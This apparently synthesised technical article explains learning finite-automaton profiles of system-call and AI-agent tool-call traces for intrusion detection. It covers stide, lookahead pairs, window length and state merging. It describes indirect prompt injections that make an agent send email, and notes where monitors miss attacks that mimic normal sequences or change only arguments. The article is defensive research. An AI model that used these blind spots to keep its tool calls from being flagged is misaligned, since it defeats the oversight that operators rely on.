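# Detecting anomalies in system-call and tool-call sequences with finite automata

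## What is a trace, and how can a detector learn from normal ones alone?

To detect anomalies in call sequences, a monitor records, in order, the operations that a program requests while it works normally. A learning procedure turns these records into a model of normal behaviour, called the profile. When later operations depart from the profile, the monitor raises an alarm or refuses them. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) introduced this computer security technique for Unix programs, and researchers have since applied it to AI agents, whose actions also form a sequence of requests. The profile can be a stored set of short sequences, a table of probabilities, or a finite automaton, which is a set of states with labelled transitions between them.

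### Processes and system calls

A process is a program in the course of running. It can compute within its own memory, but to open a file, send data over a network or start another process it has to request the service from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. A system-call trace is the ordered list of the system calls that one process makes, and Forrest and colleagues worked through this short one:

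`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close`

The process opens a file, reads from it, maps two regions of memory, opens a file again, gets its resource limits, maps another region and closes a file. The alphabet is the set of symbols that can appear in a trace. Unix had about 180 system calls at the time, so the alphabet had about 180 symbols.

System calls are worth watching because code on a disk does little harm until it runs, and a running program does its damage through system calls. The trace above deliberately leaves out the arguments (which file, how many bytes). In *system call tracing/auditing?*, a December 1996 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Somayaji (1996) asked for a way to record the calls of a process and its children on a heavily loaded production machine. He needed the relative order of the calls but few of their arguments. The existing tool, strace,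 was slow and sometimes crashed the program being traced. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, a later review by Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, points out that a process can make several million calls in a short time. Dropping the arguments kept the profile simple enough to check while the program ran.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) uses the word "agentic" only for systems that reason with a language model, take input from their surroundings, plan over several steps, call external tools or run code, and update their state based on the results. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model runs the function and returns the result, and the model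 then produces its next output. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or runs out of room for more text.

A tool-call trace is the ordered list of tool calls in one agent session. Dang (2026), in *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, uses a customer-service agent with three tools, whose normal trace is:

`read_ticket, write_summary, send_email`

Dang formally defines each element of a trace as a pair consisting of the tool's name and its arguments. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message in the agent's log to a single symbol, using the function name if there is one. Their twelve public datasets have alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols, much smaller than the alphabet of Unix system calls.

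The two kinds of trace can describe the same activity at different levels. A tool that reads a file or contacts a server does so through system calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intervenes at that level, so a tool cannot access files, the network or other processes unless *AgentBouncer* allows it. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses tool-call traces, which an operator can collect at a gateway between the agent and its tools without access to the model's prompts or reasoning. Tool-call traces are shorter and closer to the task, but they can be coarse, since one call that runs a shell command may set off thousands of system calls.

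In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a support ticket, and the agent follows them. In an example from *ToolSafe* (2026), a user asks for a summary of one day's appointments. The calendar result contains text telling the agent to email a particular address, and the agent's next call is `send_email`. The trace is `get_day_calendar_events, send_email`, and the agent has permission to use both tools.

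### Signatures, specifications and learned profiles

A signature-based intrusion detector, also called a misuse detector, compares a trace with descriptions of known attacks. Vigna and Kruegel (2005), in *Host-Based Intrusion Detection*, give a signature for an old Unix attack. An intruder writes a `.rhosts` file into another user's home directory, the login program starts, and it reads the file and admits the intruder without a password. The signature has a state for each stage, and the detector raises an alarm only when all three events have occurred in that order. Signature-based detectors dominate in practice, according to Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data*. They raise relatively few false alarms but miss many attacks, because no signature matches an attack that nobody has yet described.

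A specification-based detector uses a description of permitted behaviour that someone wrote in advance or derived from the program's code. For agents, *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written policy into rules that block a tool call either while a condition holds or until one does. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks recorded tool-call traces against declared rules about the order of events. Vigna and Kruegel note that such systems perform very well given a complete and accurate policy, but writing one for a realistic application is hard. Sekar, Gupta and colleagues add in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* that specification-based detectors catch fewer novel attacks than anomaly detectors do, especially network probing and denial of service.

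An anomaly detector learns its profile from traces of normal work, so nobody has to describe an attack or write a policy. Because the profile contains no information about attacks, the detector can flag an unknown attack as easily as a known one, provided that the attack pushes the program off its usual path. Many attacks do, because they inject foreign code or force the program through code that it rarely executes.

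The same property produces the false alarms. A profile separates behavior that the training traces support from behavior that they do not, whether or not it is harmful. Forrest and colleagues count it as a benefit that the system-call detectors they review also flagged mail-forwarding loops, failed print jobs and misconfigured systems, since an administrator may want to know about such faults. False alarms are worse when a detector blocks calls, because a legitimate action then fails if it is new.

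A detector that learns from normal traces alone also needs those traces to be free of attacks. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues warn that if the training data contains an attack, the detector may later treat similar attacks as normal. Dang assumes a verified, attack-free training set, and the system's guarantees don't cover deliberate contamination.

### A finite automaton as a profile

A deterministic finite automaton consists of a finite set of states *Q*, an alphabet *A*, a start state *q*₀, and a transition function δ that gives at most one next state for each current state and symbol. Textbook automata also mark some states as accepting. Cho and colleagues treat every state as accepting, so a trace fits the automaton if each call has a transition from the current state, and fails otherwise.

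Dang's three tools are enough for a small three-state example. Each cell gives the next state, and a dash means there is no transition.

| Current state | `read_ticket` | `write_summary` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 1 | – | – |
| 1 (ticket read) | – | 2 | – |
| 2 (summary written) | – | – | 0 |

The trace `read_ticket, write_summary, send_email` moves the automaton from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and back to 0, so it fits. Suppose a ticket contains an injected instruction to email its contents to an outsider immediately. The trace becomes `read_ticket, send_email`. The first call leads to state 1, but the row for state 1 has a dash under `send_email`, so the trace does not fit. A detector that only observes would raise an alarm. Dang's system, Praetor, checks each call before the tool runs and refuses this one, so the email is not sent.

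Cho and colleagues also measure how much of a trace fits the automaton. Their measure, replay fitness, is the number of calls for which the automaton has a transition, divided by the length of the trace. It is 3/3 for the normal trace and 1/2 for the injected one.

Dang's transitions also have guards, which are conditions on a call's arguments that must hold before the automaton takes the transition. For instance, a guard might require that the recipient's address appeared in training. The table above has no guards, so an injected instruction that takes effect after the summary and changes only the recipient would go undetected.

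### How far to generalise

The transition from state 2 back to state 0 allows sessions with two or more tickets, even if every training session had exactly one. Treating this repetition as normal is a choice, made by a person or built into the learning algorithm. Every learned profile requires such choices, because the training traces are a sample and the next legitimate trace may not be among them.

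A profile can be too strict or too loose. At one extreme, it stores the training traces in a tree and accepts only those traces and their beginnings, so it flags every legitimate session that does anything in a new order. At the other, it has a single state with a loop for each known tool, so it accepts every ordering of those tools, including the injected trace. Useful profiles lie between these extremes. One way to build them is state merging, which joins states of an automaton so that it accepts traces beyond its training set.

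To state the trade-off exactly, let *L* be the set of traces that the profile accepts, *B* the set of benign traces that can occur and *M* the set of malicious ones. The false alarms are the members of *B* outside *L*, and the missed attacks are the members of *M* inside *L*. Adding traces to *L* never increases the false alarms and never reduces the missed attacks. A different choice of *L*, rather than just a larger one, may reduce both, which is the goal of most research on new models. But if a trace belongs to both *B* and *M*, any profile built on the same symbols will either raise a false alarm when the trace is benign or miss the attack when it is malicious.

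Normal traces can show that a profile is too narrow, because it will reject some of them, but they can't show that it is too broad, because a profile that is too broad accepts them all. This is why positive examples alone, however many there are, are not in general enough to identify the automaton that produced them, a result E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 and Cho and colleagues cite. The learner therefore also needs an assumption about which unseen traces are normal.

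Dang measured both sides of the trade-off by varying how many preceding tool names each state of the automaton records. The attacks opened with harmless calls and ended in a malicious one. All of them succeeded when states recorded one name, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. But wrongly blocked calls caused 2.0% of benign tasks to fail with three names, 3.2% with four, and 7.1% with five. Failures rose because a longer history splits the same training data among more states, and the learning procedure deletes states with too few observations, along with the legitimate steps that pass through them. Three names worked best here but may not for other agents, because Dang constructed these attacks with a harmless opening of three steps. Dang also says that agents with more varied behaviour may need a longer history.

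### Two kinds of coverage

Training coverage is the extent to which the training traces contain the program's normal behaviour. For an automaton one can estimate how many traces are enough. If a legitimate transition turns up in a fraction *p* of traces, then *N* independent traces all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Cho and colleagues derive from this that, for an automaton with *r* transitions, each at least as frequent as *p*, about

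*N* = (1/*p*) · ln(*r*/ε)

traces will contain every transition at least once, except with probability ε. For a software-engineering agent with 51 transitions, *p* = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, that gives 693 traces. Steps that occur in only one trace in a thousand would need ten times as many. Real traces are not independent, and the dependence raised the requirement by about 11% on average in their measurements.

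Detection coverage depends on which attacks leave a sign that the model can detect. More training data does not improve it. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may produce an ordinary system-call trace, a limit that Forrest and colleagues acknowledged in 1996. The changed recipient in the email example is the same problem in an agent.

### Measures

Studies in this field report five main quantities.

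| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of benign items that the detector flags |
| Detection rate | Share of attack items that the detector flags |
| AUROC | Probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts whose intended harmful action takes place |
| Benign task failure rate | Share of legitimate tasks that fail because the detector blocked a call they needed |

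A false positive rate means little without its unit, which may be a single call, a window (a run of *n* consecutive calls cut from a trace), a whole trace or a task. Suppose a detector flags one benign window in a thousand and raises an alarm on any trace with a flagged window. If the errors were independent, 63% of benign traces with a thousand windows would set off an alarm. Real attacks are also rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

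Many detectors give each trace a score and leave the operator to choose a threshold. Each threshold yields a false positive rate and a detection rate, and plotting these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) summarises how well the detector ranks traces, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC allows detectors to be compared without choosing a threshold, but it does not show how many alarms to expect at the threshold in use. What counts as positive also varies. Cho and colleagues report values up to 0.94, but their positives are tasks the agent failed, not attacks.

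The last two measures apply to detectors that block calls. An agent can still complete a task after a blocked call by trying another way, so the benign task failure rate can differ considerably from the false positive rate per call. The attack success rate depends on the agent as well as the detector, since some injected instructions fail even without a defence. In Dang's three structured scenarios, 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a firewall, which is the baseline for judging the rate with one.

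## How do short windows of system calls reveal an intrusion?

The earliest profiles of system-call behaviour were lists of short sequences from normal runs, with no states or probabilities. The detector compared each new run with the list. Forrest and colleagues assumed that a program makes its calls in a locally consistent order, because its code does not change and each call has a fixed place in it. Branches and loops mean that a whole trace may never repeat, but a stretch of five or six calls usually does. Forrest and colleagues also assumed that an attack would make the program produce some short sequence that normal runs do not.

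They monitored only privileged processes, which run with the powers of root, the Unix administrator account. Such processes, which include mail servers and print programs, are attractive targets because an intruder who takes one over gains those powers. Each also does a narrow job, so its behaviour varies much less than the behaviour of human users, which most earlier anomaly detectors had tried to profile.

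### Storing windows

The learner builds the profile by sliding a fixed-length window along each normal trace, one call at a time, and storing every distinct window. If a process makes a copy of itself, the copy's calls form a separate trace. Each program gets its own profile, which holds only for one version, configuration and pattern of use.

In their later review, Forrest and colleagues illustrate this with a trace of seven calls:

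`open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, close`

A trace of *L* calls contains *L* − *w* + 1 windows of length *w*. With *w* = 3 there are five, and the profile stores them all:

1. `open, read, mmap`
2. `read, mmap, mmap`
3. `mmap, mmap, open`
4. `mmap, open, getrlimit`
5. `open, getrlimit, close`

To check a new trace, the detector slides the same window along it and looks up each sequence of calls it finds. Suppose `open` replaces the second `mmap` as the middle call.

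| Window in the new trace | Stored? | Positions that differ from the nearest stored window |
|---|---|---|
| `open, read, mmap` | yes | 0 |
| `read, mmap, open` | no | 1 |
| `mmap, open, open` | no | 1 |
| `open, open, getrlimit` | no | 1 |
| `open, getrlimit, close` | yes | 0 |

Three of the five windows are mismatches. A single altered call can cause as many mismatches as there are calls in a window, because it appears in each position as the window slides along the sequence.

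In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) stored whole windows of ten calls as trees, so that windows with the same opening calls share branches and a lookup takes at most ten comparisons. The same windows can be rewritten as a finite automaton, which is covered in a later section. The detector that stores full sequences and tests for exact matches is called stide, short for sequence time-delay embedding.

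### Lookahead pairs

The 1996 version stored less. For each call, it recorded which calls came one place later, which came two places later, and so on up to *k* places. These are lookahead pairs. A window of three corresponds to *k* = 2, and the seven-call trace then gives eleven pairs:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap`, `close` |
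| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open` | `open`, `getrlimit` |
| `getrlimit` | `close` | – |

Forrest and colleagues reported mismatches as a share of all the pairs in a trace. A trace of *L* calls, with pairs up to *k* places apart, has *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs, or 2 × (7 − 1.5) = 11 here. Three pairs in the altered trace are unfamiliar: `open` directly followed by `open`, `read` with `open` two places later, and `open` with `getrlimit` two places later. The mismatch rate is therefore 3/11, or 27%, whereas comparing whole windows gives 60%.

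A pair profile also accepts some windows that never occurred in training. Suppose the training data included a second trace, `mmap, read, close`. The window `open, read, close` appears in neither trace, so stide flags it. The pair detector raises no alarm, because every pair in the window occurs in the training data. In the first trace, `open` occurs directly before `read` and, at the end, two places before `close`. In the second, `read` occurs directly before `close`. With the same training data and window length, a pair profile accepts everything that a full-sequence profile accepts, and usually more.

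### From mismatches to an alarm

Real profiles don't contain all normal behaviour, so one mismatch isn't enough for an alarm, and the detector has to measure how serious the mismatches are. A raw count keeps growing on a server that runs for months, and a percentage shrinks as the trace gets longer, so neither is a good measure.

Hofmeyr and colleagues instead measured how far each window lies from the profile. The Hamming distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For a new window *i*, the detector takes the distance to the closest stored window:

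*d*_min(*i*) = min { *d*(*i*, *j*) : *j* in the profile }

The anomaly score of a trace is the largest *d*_min among its windows, divided by the window length to give a value between 0 and 1. In the example above, every mismatch differs from some stored window in one position, so the score is 1/3. The detector raises an alarm when *d*_min reaches a threshold. Hofmeyr and colleagues justified this distance with experiments and gave no theoretical reason for choosing it. Computing the distance is slower than a lookup because the detector must compare an unfamiliar window with every stored one, but it does this only for mismatches.

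Mismatches from an intrusion come in bursts, and the detector stide makes use of this. *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion's 2002 analysis of stide, describes its locality frame, a stretch of recent windows within which stide counts mismatches. With a frame of 20, stide reports at each call how many of the last 20 windows were unfamiliar, so ten mismatches in quick succession produce a higher count than ten spread over a day. The frame only counts mismatches, so it cannot detect an attack that produces none.

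### The experiments on sendmail and other programs

Forrest and colleagues mainly tested sendmail, a program that sends and receives mail, because its behaviour is complex and attacks on it had been published. They traced it on Sun workstations, using 112 messages they composed themselves rather than users' mail, to exercise as many normal variations as they could think of. The variations included lengths from one line to 300,000 bytes, text and encrypted content, forwarding, bounced mail and bursts of up to 20 messages. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls.

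The resulting profile was small. With a window of six, it held about 1,500 lookahead pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. Hofmeyr and colleagues used the same messages and obtained 1,318 distinct windows of ten calls, which took up 9,085 bytes. The profile for the print program lpr contained 198 windows, and the profile for the file-transfer server ftpd contained 1,017.

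A small profile matters because a detector whose profile held every possible window could never raise an alarm. Sendmail's normal traces used 53 different system calls, which can form 53¹⁰ (about 1.7 × 10¹⁷) sequences of ten. Comparing the profile with that total makes it look more selective than it is, as Hofmeyr and colleagues acknowledge, because sendmail's code can produce only some of those sequences.

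The 1996 and 1998 studies also tested whether the profile was specific to sendmail by comparing other programs' traces with it. In 1996, with a window of six, between 4.8% of pairs (for the web server httpd) and 32.1% (for a file listing with `ls -l`) were unfamiliar. In 1998, between 57% and 99% of full sequences of ten calls were unfamiliar. The higher percentages don't by themselves show that full sequences separate programs better, because one altered call can affect a larger share of sequences than of pairs. In a trace of 1,000 calls with a window of ten, it can make ten of 991 sequences unfamiliar, about 1%, but only 18 of 8,955 pairs, about 0.2%.

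The *syslogd* attack made sendmail log an overlong message, which overwrote part of the running program with the attacker's code. *Sunsendmailcp* used a special sendmail option to append a message to a file, and a local user could get root access by choosing a file such as root's `.rhosts`. The *decode* attack mailed an encoded file to an address that passed it to an unpacking program, which could then overwrite files that any user was allowed to change. *Lprcp* worked because old versions of lpr had only 1,000 names for queue files. It put a link to the victim's file in the queue, advanced lpr's counter 1,000 times so that the link's name came up again, and printed a new file, which overwrote the victim's. The *ftpd* attack used a configuration error that let users run programs with root privileges.

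| Event | Unfamiliar pairs, window 6 (1996) | Unfamiliar windows, length 10 (1998) | Anomaly score (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *syslogd* attack on sendmail | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| *sunsendmailcp* | 4.1% | 25% | 0.6 |
| *decode* | 0.3% | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| *lprcp* | 1.4% | 9% | 0.5 |
| ftpd misconfiguration | not tested | 38% | 0.7 |
| *sm565a*, failed attack on sendmail | 0.4% | 22% | 0.6 |
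| *sm5x*, failed attack on sendmail | 1.7% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Mail-forwarding loop | 1.8% | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

Every event produced some unfamiliar windows, including two attacks that failed because the system was patched against them. *Decode* produced the weakest signal. Its least visible run had only seven unfamiliar windows, and the most unusual of them differed from its closest stored window in just two of ten positions. Hofmeyr and colleagues also plotted where the mismatches occurred in one *syslogd* run and suggested that an online monitor might catch some intrusions before the intruder gets in.

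There were no false alarms on sendmail because whenever a normal test message produced a mismatch, the researchers added the new sequence to the profile. These experiments therefore show that a handful of attacks differ from a carefully assembled profile of normal mail handling. To estimate how often a detector would disturb an administrator with false alarms, the researchers needed traces from daily use.

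### Printing at two universities

Hofmeyr and colleagues collected such traces for lpr at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the University of New Mexico's Computer Science Department. The MIT data covered 2,766 print jobs from 77 machines over two weeks, and the New Mexico data covered 1,234 jobs from a single machine over 13 weeks. They could easily check that neither set contained *lprcp*, the only attack on lpr they knew of, because it needs about 1,000 print jobs in close succession and the systems never handled more than 200 a day.

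With windows of ten calls, the MIT profile contained 876 distinct sequences and hardly grew after the first 1,000 jobs. Such profiles grow unevenly, however. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (1999), Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter observed that several traces may add nothing and then several new sequences appear together, because one change in the order of calls alters every window that includes it. They smoothed the growth curve and stopped training once its slope fell below a set value, so they could apply the same rule to programs of very different complexity.

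The New Mexico profile had 569 sequences, and it differed from MIT's in content as well as size. A comparison using a shorter window found only 141 sequences in common, which was 29% of the unique sequences at MIT and 40% of those at New Mexico, although both sites ran the same version of lpr on the same operating system. Forrest and colleagues report that in later measurements with lookahead pairs, the profiles of the same programs on three machines with the same operating system version differed, on average, in 22–25% of their pairs.

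They regard this diversity as a protection because an attacker who wants to imitate normal behaviour needs to know what is normal on the target machine, and cannot learn that from the program's source code. But it also means that a site cannot borrow another site's profile. MIT's profile would have lacked 60% of the distinct sequences seen at New Mexico. The number of alarms this would have caused depends on how often the missing sequences occur, which a count of distinct sequences does not measure.

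The *lprcp* attack looked much the same at both sites. It produced 16 distinct unfamiliar sequences against the New Mexico profile and 17 against MIT's, and 16 sequences appeared in both sets. Hofmeyr and colleagues concluded that one might store such sequences as signatures of known attacks.

To estimate false positives, they trained on 700 randomly chosen MIT print jobs, tested on 2,066 others, and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold as high as possible while still catching *lprcp*. Each flagged window counted as one false positive, and the average was about one for every 100 print jobs, or two a day at MIT. Training on 1,400 jobs halved that rate. When they trained on the first 700 jobs in chronological order, they got only six false positives in the remaining 2,066 jobs, a result that random selection would rarely have produced.

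Some of these alarms pointed to real faults. Three of the six came from an attempt to print on a machine that lacked the file through which lpr contacts the print service, and the other three came from printing through symbolic links. In the random samples, one alarm came from a job so large that the disk had no room left for the log.

The false-positive rate is hard to generalise because the researchers tuned the threshold to one known attack on one program. *Lprcp* scored 0.4 on the live profiles, meaning that its most unusual window differed from every stored window in at least four of ten positions. The same threshold on sendmail would have missed the weakest run of *decode*. Lowering it to catch such an attack would have produced more false positives, but the researchers did not measure how many.

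### Why six?

Researchers initially chose the window length by experiment alone. Hofmeyr and colleagues tried lengths from 2 to 30 and found that *decode* produced no mismatches with windows shorter than six calls. Lengths above six made little difference to the anomaly score. They chose ten to leave a margin.

A longer window can lower the score. For example, an attack might replace each of the first three calls in the normal sequence `open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read` with `close`. With a window of three, `close, close, close` differs from every stored window in all three positions, so the score is 1. With a window of six, only half of the positions differ, so the score is 0.5.

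Other researchers adopted a window length of six without knowing why it worked. Tan and Maxion explained it using minimal foreign sequences. A minimal foreign sequence does not occur in the training data, although every shorter sequence inside it does. In the seven-call example, `read, mmap, open` is one because the training trace contains `read, mmap` and `mmap, open`, but not all three calls in a row.

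The rule for stide follows from this definition. Suppose that the shortest unfamiliar sequence in an attack has *m* calls.

- If the window is shorter than *m*, every window of the attack trace occurs in the training data, because otherwise the trace would contain an unfamiliar sequence shorter than *m*. Stide finds no mismatch.
- If the window has *m* calls or more, some window contains the whole unfamiliar sequence. That window cannot be in the profile, since the sequence inside it would then have occurred in training. Stide finds a mismatch, provided that the trace is at least as long as the window.

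A detector can catch an attack only if the attack's shortest unfamiliar sequence of system calls fits inside the window. The smallest window that can catch every attack in a collection is as long as the longest of these sequences.

Tan and Maxion tested the rule on artificial data. They generated a million symbols from an alphabet of eight, with 98% of them repeating the cycle 1 to 8, and inserted one minimal foreign sequence of two to nine symbols into otherwise normal test data. They ran stide on each sequence length with every window length from 2 to 15, for 112 combinations. Stide found the inserted sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never otherwise. They had built the sequences from rare fragments, and a detector based on the probability of the next symbol caught all of them, even with short windows. A later section compares stide with such statistical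 models.

They then returned to the New Mexico sendmail data. In ten of the eleven attack and error traces they list, the shortest unfamiliar sequence had two calls. The exception was one of the two *decode* recordings, which contained a single minimal foreign sequence:

`fork, connect, close, close, connect, open`

The shortest unfamiliar sequence in one recording of the *decode* intrusion has six calls, which is the only reason the window must be six calls long. A window of two would have been enough for all the other recordings. The 1996 study detected *decode* with a window of five, so its trace must have contained a shorter unfamiliar sequence, because a pair of calls that is unfamiliar within five places implies an unfamiliar sequence of at most five calls. Stillerman, Marceau and Stillman had also found in 1999, on data from a distributed application, that a window of two detected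 attacks as well as a window of six.

Minimal foreign sequences never appear in the training data, so an operator cannot calculate from normal traces alone how long the window must be to detect a future attack. In 2001, Lee and Xiang suggested that conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next call is given the preceding ones, might help. In the sendmail data, it fell to very small values at a length of six or seven. Tan and Maxion obtained a similar curve from completely random symbols, because most long sequences in a limited sample occur only once, which makes the next symbol look certain even when it is random. They also found that stide's performance did not change as they made the data more irregular.

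Tan and Maxion explain why stide needed six calls, but they also point out that nobody had traced the unfamiliar sequences in these recordings back to the attackers' actions. The six-call sequence in *decode* might therefore be legitimate behaviour that the 112 training messages happened not to produce, in which case the famous detection was a false alarm that coincided with an attack.

### Pairs against full sequences

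Most researchers after 1998 used full sequences. Warrender and colleagues wrote that these gave better discrimination than lookahead pairs, and stide was available as a program. One exception was pH, Somayaji's extension to the Linux kernel, which slowed down suspicious processes. It used pairs because they were faster and easier to implement. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) could find no published comparison of the two methods' false positives, so they made one with the New Mexico data in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*.

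Their most detailed results are for `named`, a server that translates internet domain names into addresses. They trained both detectors on 21 days of its activity, about 6.3 million calls, and tested them on the following 12 days, about 3 million calls. They treated the test period as benign, so they counted each unfamiliar call as a false positive.

| Window length | Pairs: flagged calls | Pairs: per day | Full sequences: flagged calls | Full sequences: per day |
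|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.26 | 106 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.94 | 400 | 34.24 |
| 16 | 31 | 2.65 | 1,581 | 135.35 |
| 32 | 83 | 7.11 | 17,920 | 1,534.08 |

With a window of six, pairs produced one false positive about every four days and full sequences produced nine a day. Several flagged calls may stem from the same unusual event, so an administrator might face fewer separate incidents than false positives. For xlock, a program that locks the screen, the rate with pairs was also at least ten times lower. The gap was smaller for sendmail, where full sequences produced a little over twice as many false positives, and smaller still for lpr. Inoue and Somayaji attribute the lpr result to a short training trace that came from many different machines.

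The table also shows that a window longer than necessary causes more false alarms on new but legitimate behavior, though it does not hide attacks from stide. This qualifies Tan and Maxion's remark that such a window uses more computing power but does not affect accuracy. The rule about minimal foreign sequences applies to benign traces too, so a harmless minimal foreign sequence of eight calls passes unnoticed with a window of six but triggers an alarm with a window of ten.

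Pairs produce fewer false positives because they accept many more sequences. For `named` and a window of six, Inoue and Somayaji counted 958 sequences in the full-sequence profile and 9.4 million that the pair profile would accept. They were puzzled that the pair profile was nearly 10,000 times larger but false positives differed by a factor of only 35. Their counting method may partly explain this. They multiplied the number of calls allowed at each earlier position relative to the latest call, but left out the pairs among the earlier calls. The detector has already checked those pairs by the time the latest call arrives, so many of the 9.4 million sequences would have set off an alarm a few calls earlier.

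Inoue and Somayaji also tried a third way of loosening the profile, in which the detector ignores some positions in a long window. With full sequences and a window of 12, false positives on `named` fell from 54.6 a day to 1.1 when the detector used only six positions, chosen at random. An attacker who doesn't know which positions count has to imitate normal behaviour across the whole window. The low figure remains partly unexplained, since six consecutive calls gave 9.07 false positives a day. They also checked detection against only one exploit.

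A looser profile will produce fewer false alarms, so the case for pairs depends on how many attacks they miss. Inoue and Somayaji did not measure this for the four programs. They relied on the earlier New Mexico experiments, in which both methods detected the attacks with windows of six to ten, and they accepted that pairs make it easier for an attacker to imitate normal behaviour. The 1996 results give limited support for using pairs, since pairs with a window of six detected all four of the successful attacks tested.

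## How is an automaton learned from traces, and what does it add?

A stored set of windows is already a finite automaton. If the windows have length *k*, each state is a run of *k* − 1 calls, namely the calls the program has just made. Each stored window is a transition. It leaves the state formed by the window's first *k* − 1 calls, its label is the last call, and it enters the state formed by the last *k* − 1 calls. The five windows of length three from the trace `open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, close` give five transitions:

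| From state | Call | To state |
|---|---|---|
| `open, read` | `mmap` | `read, mmap` |
| `read, mmap` | `mmap` | `mmap, mmap` |
| `mmap, mmap` | `open` | `mmap, open` |
| `mmap, open` | `getrlimit` | `open, getrlimit` |
| `open, getrlimit` | `close` | `getrlimit, close` |

At the start of a trace, there are too few calls to fill a state. Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, add shorter states for this part, here an empty start state and then `open`. This makes the automaton slightly stricter than stide, which looks up whole windows and checks nothing until the first one is full. The automaton rejects a trace that begins with `read`.

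After that, the two give the same results. Suppose again that `open` replaces the second `mmap`. The state `read, mmap` has no transition for `open`, which is the first mismatch. To continue, the detector uses the latest two calls as its state, whether or not they occurred together in training. It finds no transition for either of the next two calls, then finds one for `close`. The detector therefore reports three mismatches, the same three that stide finds.

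The window length determines how far this automaton generalises. With *k* = 3, the example trace never visits a state twice, so the automaton accepts only that trace and its prefixes. With *k* = 2, each state is a single call and `mmap` has a transition to itself, so the automaton accepts any number of `mmap` calls in a row. In effect, a window detector treats two points in a trace as the same state whenever the same *k* − 1 calls precede them.

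### Why positive examples are not enough

Other rules for choosing states are possible, and no amount of normal data can be enough to determine which is right. In 1967, Gold studied a learner that receives examples one at a time from some language, here a set of complete traces, with every member of the language eventually appearing. After each example the learner names a language, and it succeeds if it eventually names the right one and never changes its answer afterwards. Gold proved that no learner can succeed from positive examples on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. The regular languages, those that finite automata can accept, form such a class.

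A program that opens a file, reads it one or more times and closes it shows why. Let *F*ₙ be the set of traces with at most *n* reads, and *F*∞ the set with no upper limit. Suppose we show the learner the trace with one read repeatedly until it answers *F*₁, then add the trace with two reads until it answers *F*₂, and so on. If the learner never answers some *F*ₙ, it has failed to learn that set. Otherwise, it sees every trace in *F*∞ but changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails to learn *F*∞.

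An anomaly detector learns without negative examples, such as a trace with four reads marked "impossible", which alone would rule out *F*∞. Ghosh, Michael and Schatz point out in *A Real-Time Intrusion Detection System Based on Learning Program Behavior* that this makes learning easier in one respect. Building an automaton that merely accepts its training data is simple, whereas inferring automata is intractable in several other settings. The difficulty is choosing among the many automata that accept the data.

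### Merging the states of a prefix tree

State merging starts from a prefix tree of the training traces, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. It then joins the states that are equivalent under an explicit rule.

For example, three training traces might each show a program opening a file, reading it and closing it, with one read in the first trace, two in the second and three in the third. Their prefix tree has eight states.

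| State | Calls so far | Calls seen next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | `open` |
| 1 | `open` | `read` |
| 2 | `open, read` | `read`, `close` |
| 3 | `open, read, close` | none |
| 4 | `open, read, read` | `read`, `close` |
| 5 | `open, read, read, close` | none |
| 6 | `open, read, read, read` | `close` |
| 7 | `open, read, read, read, close` | none |

The k-tails rule, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972, merges two states if the same continuations of up to *k* calls follow them. This *k* is unrelated to the window length. With *k* = 1, only the last column matters. States 2 and 4 have the same entries there, so they merge, and so do the end states 3, 5 and 7.

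The merged state 2/4 now has two transitions for `read`. One is the old step from 2 to 4, which has become a loop, and the other leads to state 6. To keep the automaton deterministic, the learner folds state 6 into the merged state. Four states remain: the start, the state after `open`, a state with a loop for `read`, and the end. The automaton now accepts one or more reads.

With *k* = 2 the loop disappears. Two more reads can follow state 2 but only one can follow state 4, so the states are not merged and the automaton accepts exactly the three training traces. A larger *k* requires more evidence for a merge and generalises less. In Gold's terms, choosing *k* = 1 amounts to guessing *F*∞ and choosing *k* = 2 to guessing *F*₃, and the traces are consistent with both.

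Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina introduced in 1994, uses frequencies. Suppose that *n*₁ traces reach one state and *f*₁ of them continue with a given call, and that the corresponding numbers for another state are *n*₂ and *f*₂. Alergia regards the two states as compatible on that call if

|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

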